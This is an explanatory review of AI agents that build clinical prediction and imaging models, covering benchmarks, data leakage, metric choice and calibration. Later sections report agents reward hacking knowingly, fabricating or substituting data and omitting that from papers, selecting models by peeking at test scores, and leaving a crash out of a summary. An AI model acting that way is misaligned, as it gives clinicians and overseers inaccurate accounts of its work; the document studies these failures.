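AMID beat the best of the three earlier systems on 19 challenges and tied on the other. The table shows a selection.

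| Challenge | Metric | Best of three systems, 2025 | AMID, 2026 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta on CT | Dice | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Stroke lesions on MRI | Dice | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cells in microscope images | F1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Abnormal teeth on X-rays | average precision | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Tissue types on pathology slides | Dice | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Pancreatic tumour on MRI | Dice | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
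| Layout of brain arteries on CT | accuracy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Ultrasound enhancement | local correlation | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

AMID matched or beat the human reference on four of the 20 challenges, and its median score was about 80% of the human one. Liu and colleagues did not calculate percentiles, so AMID has no single figure to compare with R&D-Agent's 12.15.

The human column is only a rough guide. The competitions never released their test sets, so Kenia and colleagues made new ones by splitting the public training data. The agents therefore had less training data than the human teams and were tested on different images. The smaller training set is a disadvantage for the agents, but the public test cases could favour them, because a pretrained model that AMID downloads may already have been trained on some of those cases. The gate's published checks do not cover this possibility.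 Such overlap could affect the cell result, for which AMID fine-tuned a public cell-segmentation model.

Some of AMID's results were weak. In the brain-artery task, the model has to identify which connecting arteries a patient has. On CT, AMID's final version defaulted to one fixed layout instead of reading the layout from each scan, so it tied with AIDE at 0.33. It still passed the gate, which checks whether the evidence is valid but does little to test whether the model is useful. Any search with a deadline will tend to favour methods that score well early. In ultrasound enhancement, the more promising type of network trained slowly and unstably, so AMID dropped it after poor early scores and kept a safer method that ended up far below the human result.

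### Better agents or a better language model?

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, so AMID's design may not deserve all the credit. Liu and colleagues reran the three older systems with GPT-5.5 on three of the challenges:

| Challenge | Older systems with GPT-5 (best) | Older systems with GPT-5.5 (best) | AMID with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal teeth (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Tissue types on slides (Dice) | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
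| Layout of brain arteries on MRI (accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

How much of the improvement comes from the newer language model depends on the task. On the pathology slides, the newer model accounts for almost all of the improvement, and with it the older systems went from nothing to nearly AMID's level without any redesign. On the dental X-rays, the newer model did not help the older systems at all. AMID's search there led to a solution that combined a standard object detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw.

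Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from organising and verifying the work. Three challenges with one score per system are weak evidence for this, especially since replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 lowered AMID's dental score from 0.49 to 0.25 and raised its pathology score from 0.56 to 0.64. They have not yet run AMID without its verification gates, a test they list among their next steps, so the gates' contribution is unknown.

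### Models built from patient records

Agents do better with tables and patient records, where training takes less computation and standard methods work well. The newest results are from *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research benchmark of 75 healthcare tasks. In eleven of them, the agent must build a model to predict either a future event in a patient's record or cancer survival. The agent explores the raw data, chooses a method, trains the model and submits predictions for patients whose outcomes it cannot see.

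To pass an event task, an agent must build a model whose AUROC at least matches that of a reference model, which uses gradient boosting, a standard method for tabular data, on counts of the entries in each record. To pass a survival task, the agent's model must beat two established statistical methods on all three metrics. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks, and the other five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, each passed at least seven.

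This is good evidence that current agents can match competent routine work on prepared records. It is weaker evidence about expert work, because the reference models are sensible starting points, not the best a specialist team could build. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, and even eleven passes out of eleven are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 24%. In the failed survival runs, the predicted probabilities were not accurate enough, sometimes even when the agent's own validation scores looked good.

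These agents are newer than the one used for AMID's results, and they are improving quickly from version to version. Across all 75 tasks, most of which do not involve building a model, Claude Opus 5 passed 32% and Opus 5.5 passed 57%. AMID's imaging scores may soon be as outdated as those of the three systems it replaced.

Models described as having "comparable performance" can still differ, as a study of real hospital data shows. *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* (Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 2,604 patients aged 65 or over who had hip fracture surgery at Sheba Medical Center in Israel to predict who would die within a year. The researchers built ten kinds of model by hand and chose the best, a gradient-boosting model. They also gave ChatGPT-o3 a structured prompt and ran its code unchanged. ChatGPT-o3 wrote the program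 once and a person ran it, so it was not working as an agent. The program called TPOT, an older automated tool that searches for a good combination of methods.

The two models had almost the same AUROC but made very different predictions for the 521 test patients. The patient counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Built by hand | From ChatGPT-o3's code |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.844 |
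| Deaths correctly predicted (of 186) | 109 | 165 |
| Deaths missed | 77 | 21 |
| Survivors wrongly flagged (of 335) | 32 | 122 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The automated model flagged twice as many patients as the hand-built one. It missed far fewer deaths but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Which model is better depends on what the hospital does with a flag. If a flag leads to an extra check-up, the automated model may well be preferable, but if it leads to a scarce bed in a specialist unit, the hand-built one probably is. The two models rank patients about equally well, so moving a cut-off could also bring their error rates closer together. A clinician who ran the code unchanged would get the automated model's balance of errors without having chosen it.

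The close match in AUROC also needs some caution because, with a test set of this size, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Logistic regression, the traditional statistical method, reached 0.838, so this dataset is a poor test of modelling skill. Shuchami and colleagues did not run TPOT without the language model, and TPOT may account for most of the performance. Specialists also wrote the prompt, modelled it on their own analysis and checked the data first. Shuchami and colleagues say the automated route would still need expert oversight.

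### Where in the work agents fail

Final scores do not show which step went wrong. *AutoMedBench*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, scored thousands of agent runs on medical imaging tasks at five stages: planning, setting up the software, checking that the method works, running it on the test cases and submitting the results. On average, agents did best at setup and worst at checking the method. Of the tagged errors, 38.1% concerned submission and 37.7% concerned verification, while only 0.9% came from misunderstanding the task.

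This fits the M3Builder result, where agents repaired crashes well but gained little from reflecting on their work. The evidence is indirect because, according to UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA's project page, *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, the agents only ran pretrained models and were not allowed to train or fine-tune any. A language model also graded the planning, setup and validation stages, so the finding about validation depends partly on that model's judgement.

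The benchmark's overall score can also mislead, because half of it is for the agent's process and half is for the result. An agent that earned 90% for its process and produced segmentations with a mean Dice of 0.30 would score 60 out of 100. This scoring is reasonable for studying agents, but a hospital choosing a clinical model would want to see the Dice score separately.

### What a benchmark decides in advance

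ReX-MLE and HealthAgentBench gave every agent a defined task, a metric, labelled training cases and a test set with hidden answers. In a hospital, somebody has to choose the patients, obtain the labels and decide whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Clinical projects often go wrong at these steps. A model can score very well on the wrong patients or against unreliable labels.

M3Bench left a little more to the agents, but its dataset descriptions still specified several choices. The description for a brain-scan dataset named the column that held the diagnosis and the three diagnoses to use. It also capped the data at 1,000 training and 200 test cases and required balanced classes. Balanced classes make a model easier to train, but a test set with equal numbers of each diagnosis does not resemble the patient mix at most clinics.

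The Data Engineer agent in M3Builder had to divide the cases when a dataset came without a split. Its instructions were to divide them randomly, with no requirement to keep each patient's images together. The coding agents in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) look for patient or slide identifiers before dividing the images. Two of the three public datasets in that test had neither, so the agents had to split them image by image.

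*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier agent benchmarks, five of which reported neither calibration nor external validation.

The most important difference between ReX-MLE and a hospital is who holds the test labels. Kenia and colleagues withheld them from the agents in ReX-MLE, so an agent that makes a mistake with the data usually scores lower. In a hospital, the same agent may build the model and also prepare its test. If it then puts images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, the score goes up even though the model is no better.

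## Which errors leave the output looking correct?

When an agent makes a silent error, the program finishes without an error message, the numbers look believable and the agent writes them up. Examples include putting one patient's images in both the training set and the test set, or setting a wrong limit in the line of code that selects patients. A crash, by contrast, produces an error message that the agent can read and act on.

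The closest medical study of these errors comes from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo a published analysis whose answers they already had. The study tested one agent doing statistical modelling on one dataset that people had cleaned beforehand. It did not test training image classifiers, although some of the same mistakes could occur in any program an agent writes.

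### An eye study repeated by an agent

The original researchers followed 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The treatment is a course of injections into the eye. The researchers published their script and their data, which cover 118,255 clinic visits between 2008 and 2020. They measured how long an eye took to reach good vision (70 letters on a standard chart), how long it kept good vision, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters.

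The analysis uses two standard methods. A Kaplan-Meier curve estimates what share of eyes has reached an outcome by each point in time, allowing for eyes whose follow-up ended early. A Cox model estimates how much each characteristic changes the rate at which eyes reach the outcome, expressed as a hazard ratio. The reference hazard ratio for five more letters of starting vision was 1.434, which means that eyes with that advantage reached good vision at a 43% higher rate.

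Wu and colleagues gave the agent three levels of guidance. At the first level, it proposed research questions from the data alone. At the second, it received the three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a detailed plan from the researchers. They ran each level three times in each of three versions of the product: Chat, Code (which runs programs on the user's computer) and Cowork (which has the most autonomy and may choose the programming language). Of the 27 runs, 18 included an analysis, and one of those 18 failed completely.

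The 17 completed analyses gave almost identical Kaplan-Meier results. The median time to good vision, for example, was always 2.03 or 2.04 years. Someone who checked only these figures would have found nothing wrong, but several of the analyses contained serious errors:

| Quantity | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes in the first analysis | 5,978 | 5,794 in seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan |
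| Hazard ratio for five more letters | 1.434 | 1.219 to 1.264 in four of the eight completed runs with the researchers' plan |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.867 in one run |

The code used a strict inequality, which excluded cases exactly at a limit, while the reference includes them. This removed 184 eyes, or 3% of the group, in each of the six Chat and Code runs that used the agent's own plan. The median barely changed, but cases at a limit can differ from the rest. In a study of hospital deaths, for example, the same error could remove everyone who died on the day of admission.

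In their plan, the researchers told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox formula and explained why. The plan also described a data layout that splits each eye's follow-up into intervals, and every run that used this layout included the injection count anyway. Eyes receive injections during follow-up partly in response to how they are doing, so adjusting for the count can hide part of the effect of starting vision. In four runs, the apparent benefit of starting with five more letters of vision fell from 43% to between 22% and 26%. In the other four, the hazard ratio hardly changed, so a correct-looking result did not show that the formula followed the plan.

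Concordance is similar to AUROC, but for outcomes that happen over time. It is the share of comparable pairs of eyes in which the model gives the higher rate to the eye that reached the outcome first. One Cowork run used Python instead of R and split the follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Concordance rose to 0.867, which most readers would take as a sign of a better model. The error was visible in the row count, but only someone who knew the correct count would notice it.

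The same run got the direction of another result wrong. According to its summary, eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical and confidently explained it instead of looking for a fault in the code.

In one analysis, the agent planned to treat starting vision as a continuous measurement, but its script entered vision as categories and crashed. The agent corrected the problem and reran the analysis. Its summary gave the new results without mentioning the crash or the change, so a reader could easily match the numbers to the wrong script.

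Other errors concerned interpretation. One summary recommended the drug aflibercept as superior for reaching good vision, although the original study found no such difference. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, which is correct per eye-chart letter and equivalent to the reference value of 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵ = 1.44). But a clinician who assumed the usual five-letter unit would conclude that starting vision has little effect.

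The agent nearly always copied numbers accurately from its logs into its text. Most of these errors were already in the log, so comparing the text with the log would have missed them. Of the 17 narrative summaries, eight were satisfactory on every criterion, seven had minor issues and two had clinically meaningful errors.

### Why a good plan or a second run is not enough

All nine of the agent's plans named suitable statistical methods, but two of the most precise plans led to the worst analyses. One was the plan whose script crashed. The other plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the correct count of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

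Nine plans are too few to show that planning makes no difference, and the researchers' detailed plan corrected the selection of eyes in seven of the eight completed runs that used it. (The article's text reports that it did so in all eight, but the run-by-run table lists one with 5,809 eyes.) Still, the results show that a reader who approves a plan cannot assume that the code follows it.

Wu and colleagues suggest that language models may produce prose and code through separate processes, or lose track of the plan in a long session, but they did not test either explanation. A plan in ordinary language also leaves small choices open, such as whether a limit is itself included, and this may be part of the reason. Such ambiguity cannot explain the injection count error, because the researchers' plan explicitly excluded that count. Wu and colleagues think language models are more reliable at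 reproducing what a text includes than at omitting what it tells them to leave out.

This weakens a safeguard in Zhao and colleagues' prototype, where the clinician checks a written specification before the agent starts. The clinician can catch a misunderstood goal this way, but not an error the agent makes later when writing the code.

Repeating the analysis helps only if the runs make different mistakes. If each run had an independent 50% chance of using the strict inequality, the chance of all six Chat and Code runs doing so would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. More likely, the language model tends to write the condition that way. A user who ran the analysis three times and got 5,794 each time would probably become more confident in a wrong number.

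Repeating the analysis would have revealed some of the other errors. Given the researchers' plan, the three Chat runs produced hazard ratios of 1.260, 1.219 and about 1.430, so a user would have seen that the results were unstable. But two of the three were wrong, so a user who went with the majority would have rejected the accurate one.

In separate sessions without the data, the model could give the paper's correct group size of 5,978 and its hazard ratio of 1.43. In the analysis sessions, however, the agent reported a group size of 5,794 without comment. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent ran its analyses instead of reciting the paper. They accept that knowledge of the paper may have influenced its choice of methods, in which case its plans would probably be worse on unpublished data.

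### Checks that the agent ran only on request

A Cox model assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant over time. It can also become unreliable when two variables carry much the same information, as drug and treatment period do in these data. Statisticians routinely test for both problems. None of the original runs included these tests, and only one mentioned the assumption of constant hazard ratios.

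In a later round, Wu and colleagues told the agent to run diagnostic checks and fix any violations. It ran the checks in 17 of 18 runs, though the article gives this figure for the test of shared information in one place and for the constant-ratio test in another. The agent could evidently run these tests but did not do so by default, so a clinician who had never heard of them would not have received them.

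The researchers' own checks also found that several variables in the reference analysis violated the constant-ratio assumption, and that its Cox model ignored the fact that two eyes can belong to one patient. The agent's models ignored this too, so comparing them with the reference could not have revealed the error.

### The same patient in training and test

Related measurements from one patient do more damage when they appear in both the training and test sets. For example, a public brain MRI dataset contains 3,064 image slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. That is about 13 slices per patient, and neighbouring slices show much the same anatomy.

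If a program shuffles the slices into five equal parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, almost every test slice comes from a patient who also has slices in the training data. When a test slice comes from a patient with 13 slices, that patient is absent from the training data only if the other 12 slices also landed in the test part. Each has a one-in-five chance of doing so, so the probability is about 0.2¹², or four in a billion. Even for a patient with three slices, it is only 4%.

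Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of patient overlap. They trained four networks with the data split by patient and again with it split by slice, keeping each part's size and mix of tumours the same. Splitting by slice put 224 of the 233 patients in more than one part. The table shows balanced accuracy (macro recall).

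| Network | Split by patient | Split by slice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 |

The four-point gain removes most of the apparent errors. ResNet50 misclassified 84 of the 708 meningioma slices when each patient's slices were confined to either the training or the test set, and 31 when they could appear in both. The model's probabilities also looked more trustworthy with the overlapping split. The gap persisted when Li and Oluwadare retrained two of the networks with new random splits and starting points. They could not establish how much of the gap came from the networks recognising patients, because slices from one patient also share scanner settings and tumour position.

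Leakage can inflate a score far more when the real signal is weak. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In one experiment they assigned the diagnoses to patients at random, so there was no real signal to learn. Accuracy was 50%, as expected, when they split the data by patient, but 95% when they split it by slice. The networks had presumably learned to match test slices to training slices from the same patient and repeat the label.

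Removing duplicate images does not solve the problem. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in the dataset. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined popular collections that repackage these slices with others. In the largest, 28.8% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Of the test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from a patient who also appeared in the training set. When they removed the near-duplicates and retested nine types of network, balanced accuracy changed by less than one point on average. The test set still contained other slices from patients in the training set, so the stable score could falsely reassure an auditor.

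A second dataset offers no protection if it overlaps with the first. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of another popular collection was also in the largest one, although researchers have used the two as separate datasets.

People rather than agents trained the models in these three studies, and they still split the data by slice rather than by patient. *DUET-Net*, a 2026 paper on brain tumour classification, did so because its version of the 3,064 slices no longer had patient identifiers. The paper acknowledges that its scores do not show how well the model would perform on new patients. An agent given the same folder would also lack the identifiers and, unless it stopped to ask, would probably shuffle the slices, as M3Builder's instructions tell its agent to do when a dataset has no ready-made split.

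*ReclAIm* used the original version of this dataset, with identifiers, and its developers kept each patient's slices together. The published prompts point the agents to folders that were already split, so the experiments do not show whether the agents would have split the data correctly. The system also calculates its scores per image, so 13 slices from one patient count as 13 cases.

### Information from after the prediction

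Leakage can also come from the columns of a table. A model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital should use only what staff know at admission. Hospital records also contain the length of stay and later procedures and complications, which help to predict death in old records but do not exist yet when a new patient arrives.

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use variables unavailable at the time of prediction. Its tasks included artificial hospital data with known faults and real admissions from the United States and China. In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each completed ten runs with instructions that stated no time limit on the data, and both chose invalid variables in every run. When the instructions stated that the prediction takes place at admission, neither agent chose invalid variables in any of its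 ten runs.

An explicit rule against using invalid variables looks like an easy fix, but the evidence is limited. Zero errors in ten runs is consistent with a true error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Older models also followed the rule less reliably. In August, DeepSeek-chat broke it in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, although complete logs of those runs do not exist. Claude Fable 5.1, tested in a chat session, used no invalid variables with or without the rule. Independent clinical experts have not yet checked which variables the benchmark counts as invalid.

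Bao and colleagues also ran a simple program, with no language model, that adds whichever variable most improves the score. It chose the invalid variables too. The risk therefore comes from pursuing a validation score, and it applies to any system that does so. Giving the variables misleading names did not change the agents' choices, so a filter that looks for suspicious names would not be enough.

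Using invalid variables only slightly changed AUROC, the usual headline score, so the problem was hard to detect from it. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is more informative when deaths are rare, changed much more. For one baseline model, AUPRC was 0.45 with the invalid variables and 0.27 without them.

### A poorly chosen metric

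Agents may also report a valid number that doesn't measure what the clinician needs to know. For example, an agent that reported only AUROC in the hip-fracture study would have made no arithmetic error, but the clinician would not have learned that one model missed far more deaths than the other.

The best controlled test of how agents choose metrics was not specific to medicine. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language models could not have seen the answers. The language models behind both systems are now old.

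Researchers gave each system two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted some test labels to lower one of the two scores. A system could flatter its results by reporting only the higher score.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently chose the more flattering metric. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested metric in 16 of 40 runs, instead using others such as F1 or a measure of its own.

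Agent Laboratory usually picked one of the first four datasets on a list of 20. The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest group of datasets 18% of the time when the list showed no earlier results, and 47% of the time when it showed the best previous score on each dataset.

Nobody has repeated these tests with clinical models. If agents behave the same way with them, a clinician who asks for "accuracy and sensitivity" might receive a different report from one who asks for "sensitivity and accuracy". Replacing sensitivity with accuracy would matter more, because it could hide the fact that a model misses every case of a rare disease.

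### The best of many runs

An agent can train dozens of models in a day. If it tests all of them on the test set and reports the best score, that score will be too high even though each test was run correctly.

Suppose an agent picks the most accurate of 20 models on a test set of 200 patients, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the chosen model would appear to be about 85% accurate. With 100 models, it would appear to be about 87% accurate. In both cases, its expected accuracy on new patients would still be 80%. The real inflation is usually smaller, because models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the model on a validation set keeps this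 inflation out of the test result.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the two research systems keep to this rule. For each of 20 projects, they ranked five candidate experiments from best to worst, with the same order for training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst validation result had the best test result. A system that ignored the test set would make the same choices before and after the reversal.

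| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time. Its developers had let the step that compares candidates see the test scores. The finished paper would include a normal-looking test result and omit the rejected candidates. This is a design flaw in two general research systems, and developers can prevent it by hiding the test labels, as ReX-MLE did.

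### Invented and substituted data

In the same study, Luo and colleagues checked for leakage by reversing 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With 20% of the test labels wrong, even a model that had learned the true rule perfectly would score about 80%. A clearly higher score would mean that the system had seen the test labels or changed the test.

The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, and the researchers found no sign that it had looked at the test labels. Agent Laboratory also used partial or generated data in two of its 20 runs, and recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. It left the change out of both papers, and The AI Scientist v2 left it out of some of its papers.

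Testing a program on a small sample is normal, but reporting the result as if it came from the full dataset is an error. In a clinical project, the equivalent would be a pneumonia model whose reported accuracy came from a few hundred convenient images or from simulated patients.

In *MLR-Bench* (2025), another general benchmark, Claude Code reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment in eight of ten research tasks, sometimes even after being explicitly told not to fabricate results. In one case, the logs showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had simulated the results. A human reviewer became suspicious only because the scores were unrealistically good. A language model counted the cases, and the agents date from early 2025, so the 80% rate is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

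*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews several later studies that found similar problems in general research agents. One, *Into the Unknown*, recorded 114 integrity failures, most of which involved work the agent had never done or numbers that did not match its own records. Other agents defended explanations that their own data contradicted, much like the eye-study agent with its reversed effect.

The medical evidence on invented results is limited but more encouraging. In nearly all of Wu and colleagues' runs, the reported numbers matched the code's output. However, the agent had a complete, clean dataset and an analysis that ran quickly. Agents may be more likely to substitute data when training takes days or files are missing, but nobody has tested this with clinical models.

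### Raising the score without doing the task

Reward hacking is when an agent improves its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, whether or not it intends to deceive. Bao and colleagues apply the term to the use of length of stay in a model meant for admission.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents do this when an honest alternative exists. Their three tasks use artificial tables of numbers, so the findings are general, but one task closely resembles patient overlap. Each row belongs to an entity, which could stand for a patient, and the value to predict is:

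y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

- **βᵀx** is the part that a model can learn from the row's 50 measurements, **x**, each multiplied by a weight in **β**.
- **bₑ** is a fixed offset for entity **e**, unrelated to the measurements.
- **noise** is random variation.

Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, an agent can average an entity's known values and look up that entity's offset instead of predicting it. The lookup gives an excellent score on the public test set but is useless on a hidden test set with new entities.

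In the second task, the training data contained deliberately planted near-duplicates of test rows. In the third, the labels were assigned at random with equal probability, so the correct accuracy to report was about 50%.

Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each attempted 180 versions of the tasks. Two language models judged the results and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the entity task, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the coin flips. Across agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Opus 4.6.

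In half of these runs, agents were asked only for the best public score, so it is debatable whether a lookup counts as cheating there. A hospital might want a model that uses a returning patient's earlier results. The other half are a fairer test, because the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and entity overlap. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

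This seems to conflict with LeakBench, where one sentence about the time of prediction eliminated the problem in two newer models. The difference may be due to the models. It may also be due to the instructions, because an agent can check a rule about timing column by column, but to avoid entity overlap it has to rethink how it makes and tests its predictions.

The agents usually showed signs of knowing what they were doing but submitted the inflated solution anyway. Prasad and colleagues had another language model read the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of those runs contained such signs, such as the agent naming the shortcut or questioning the method.

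## Do good test scores carry over to patients?

A model can perform poorly in patient care even if its code is correct and its test set is free of leakage. The training and test cases usually come from the same collection, with the same scanners, staff habits and mix of patients, so a model may score well by relying on patterns that hold only there. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not show whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

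### Recognising the treatment instead of the disease

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on radiographs. Many of the pneumothorax images in a hospital's archive therefore also show a drain, and a model can score well by detecting the drain, a kind of cue called a shortcut. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need it, and raise false alarms for recovering patients who still have a drain.

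This is the central case in the study by Zhao and colleagues, first posted in April 2026. In the public collection they used, 59.9% of the training images with pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 10.2% of the images without pneumothorax. A program that relied only on the presence of a drain would have reached an AUROC of 0.746 on the test set.

The clinician's request asked for a pneumothorax model and warned about the drains. The agent turned it into a specification with AUROC as the main metric and an explicit requirement to reduce the influence of drains. It wrote a first working program, then improved it in a loop of up to 30 rounds:

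1. The agent changes the code.
2. The program trains for 40 minutes and scores the model on the validation set.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous code.

The agent never saw the test set, which the researchers used once, after the loop had ended.

For the drain problem, the agent combined several known techniques. It balanced the training batches across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It also added a second output that tried to predict the drain, and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction fail, a method called gradient reversal. Two further techniques discouraged overconfident predictions. The researchers compared the result with a model trained without any of these measures:

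| | Without measures | With measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted probability for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Share of false alarms that involved a drain | 60% | 31% |
| Partial correlation between prediction and drain | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The partial correlation fell by almost half. It measures how closely the predictions follow the presence of a drain after accounting for the true diagnosis, and zero means no link. Patients with drains made up only about 10% of those without pneumothorax but still had about three times that share of the false alarms. A revised version of the study, which trained the model on a different collection, reports a larger fall in the partial correlation, from 0.53 to 0.07.

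The share of false alarms that occur in patients with drains is a weak measure by itself, because it also falls if the model raises more false alarms in patients without drains. The April version does not report overall accuracy for either model, so readers cannot rule this out.

It is also unclear why the agent kept the improvements. The validation images presumably had the same link between drains and disease, so relying on drains would raise the validation AUROC, and the rule in step 3 could easily discard a change that discouraged this reliance. The agent evidently looked at more than AUROC, since it strengthened the gradient reversal after finding that a weaker setting did little. But according to its published instructions, it should choose a version by the main metric alone.

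Several people had to know about the drain beforehand. The clinician named it in the request. The images had no drain labels, so the researchers had already used their system to build a drain detector from another collection, in which people had marked the drains. The agent needed the detector's labels to confirm the clinician's warning, which it did by comparing them with the diagnoses. The same detector supplied the labels for measuring the improvement, so any drains it missed would be unlabelled in both the training and the evaluation.

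The loop also improved models for simpler requests, though the comparison was with the agent's own first attempt, not an engineer's model. When the request was not to miss a single melanoma, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.94. At a specificity of 80%, sensitivity rose from 0.60 to 0.91, so the model still missed about nine in every 100 melanomas. The test images in the April version came from the same public collections as the training images, so these results don't show how the models would perform at another hospital.

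### Two models with the same AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Suppose doctors give a preventive treatment to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Model A predicts the risk correctly for 1,000 patients, and model B predicts twice the correct risk for each of them.

| Patients | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Patients who have the event |
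|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 8% | 24 |
| 300 | 8% | 16% | 24 |
| 100 | 30% | 60% | 30 |

Doubling the predicted risks leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so both models have an AUROC of 0.70. But doctors treat 100 patients if they follow model A and 400 if they follow model B. The 300 extra patients have a true risk of 8%, too low for the doctors to consider treatment worthwhile, and 276 of them would never have had the event. Raising the threshold to 20% for model B would solve the problem, but someone would first have to know that its predicted risks were twice as high as they should be.

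A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean predicted risk and the observed rate in each group of predictions, weighted by group size. It is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.078 for model B and zero for model A.

### What Auto-MD-bench tested

Zhou and colleagues designed Auto-MD-bench, released in October 2026, to measure calibration and external validation. It has 15 prediction tasks from 10 clinical datasets, all of which use structured patient data, not images. Seven tasks concern survival, such as time to death from breast cancer. Five are yes-or-no predictions, such as death in intensive care or readmission within 30 days. The other three involve hourly warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

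The benchmark compares four agents: the research systems AIDE and The AI Scientist v2, OpenAI's Codex, and Autoresearch. Autoresearch is Codex with instructions to try one change at a time and keep only changes that improve the validation score, much like the loop in the pneumothorax study. All four used the language model Qwen3.8 Flash and had up to 12 hours per run and no internet access.

Each agent received labelled training data and the test patients' data without their outcomes. It could check the format of its predictions but never saw a test score. The researchers kept the outcomes outside the agent's environment and scored the predictions after the run. They ran each agent three times on each task, and 168 of the 180 runs produced a valid file. All 12 failures came from The AI Scientist v2, mostly because of malformed columns or wrong rows.

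For comparison, the researchers trained simple models with fixed settings. The scores below exclude invalid runs and range from 0, for uninformative predictions, to 1, for perfect ones.

| | Mean score | Mean calibration error | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models | 0.487 | 0.027 | |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 | 45 of 45 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 | 45 of 45 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 | 45 of 45 |
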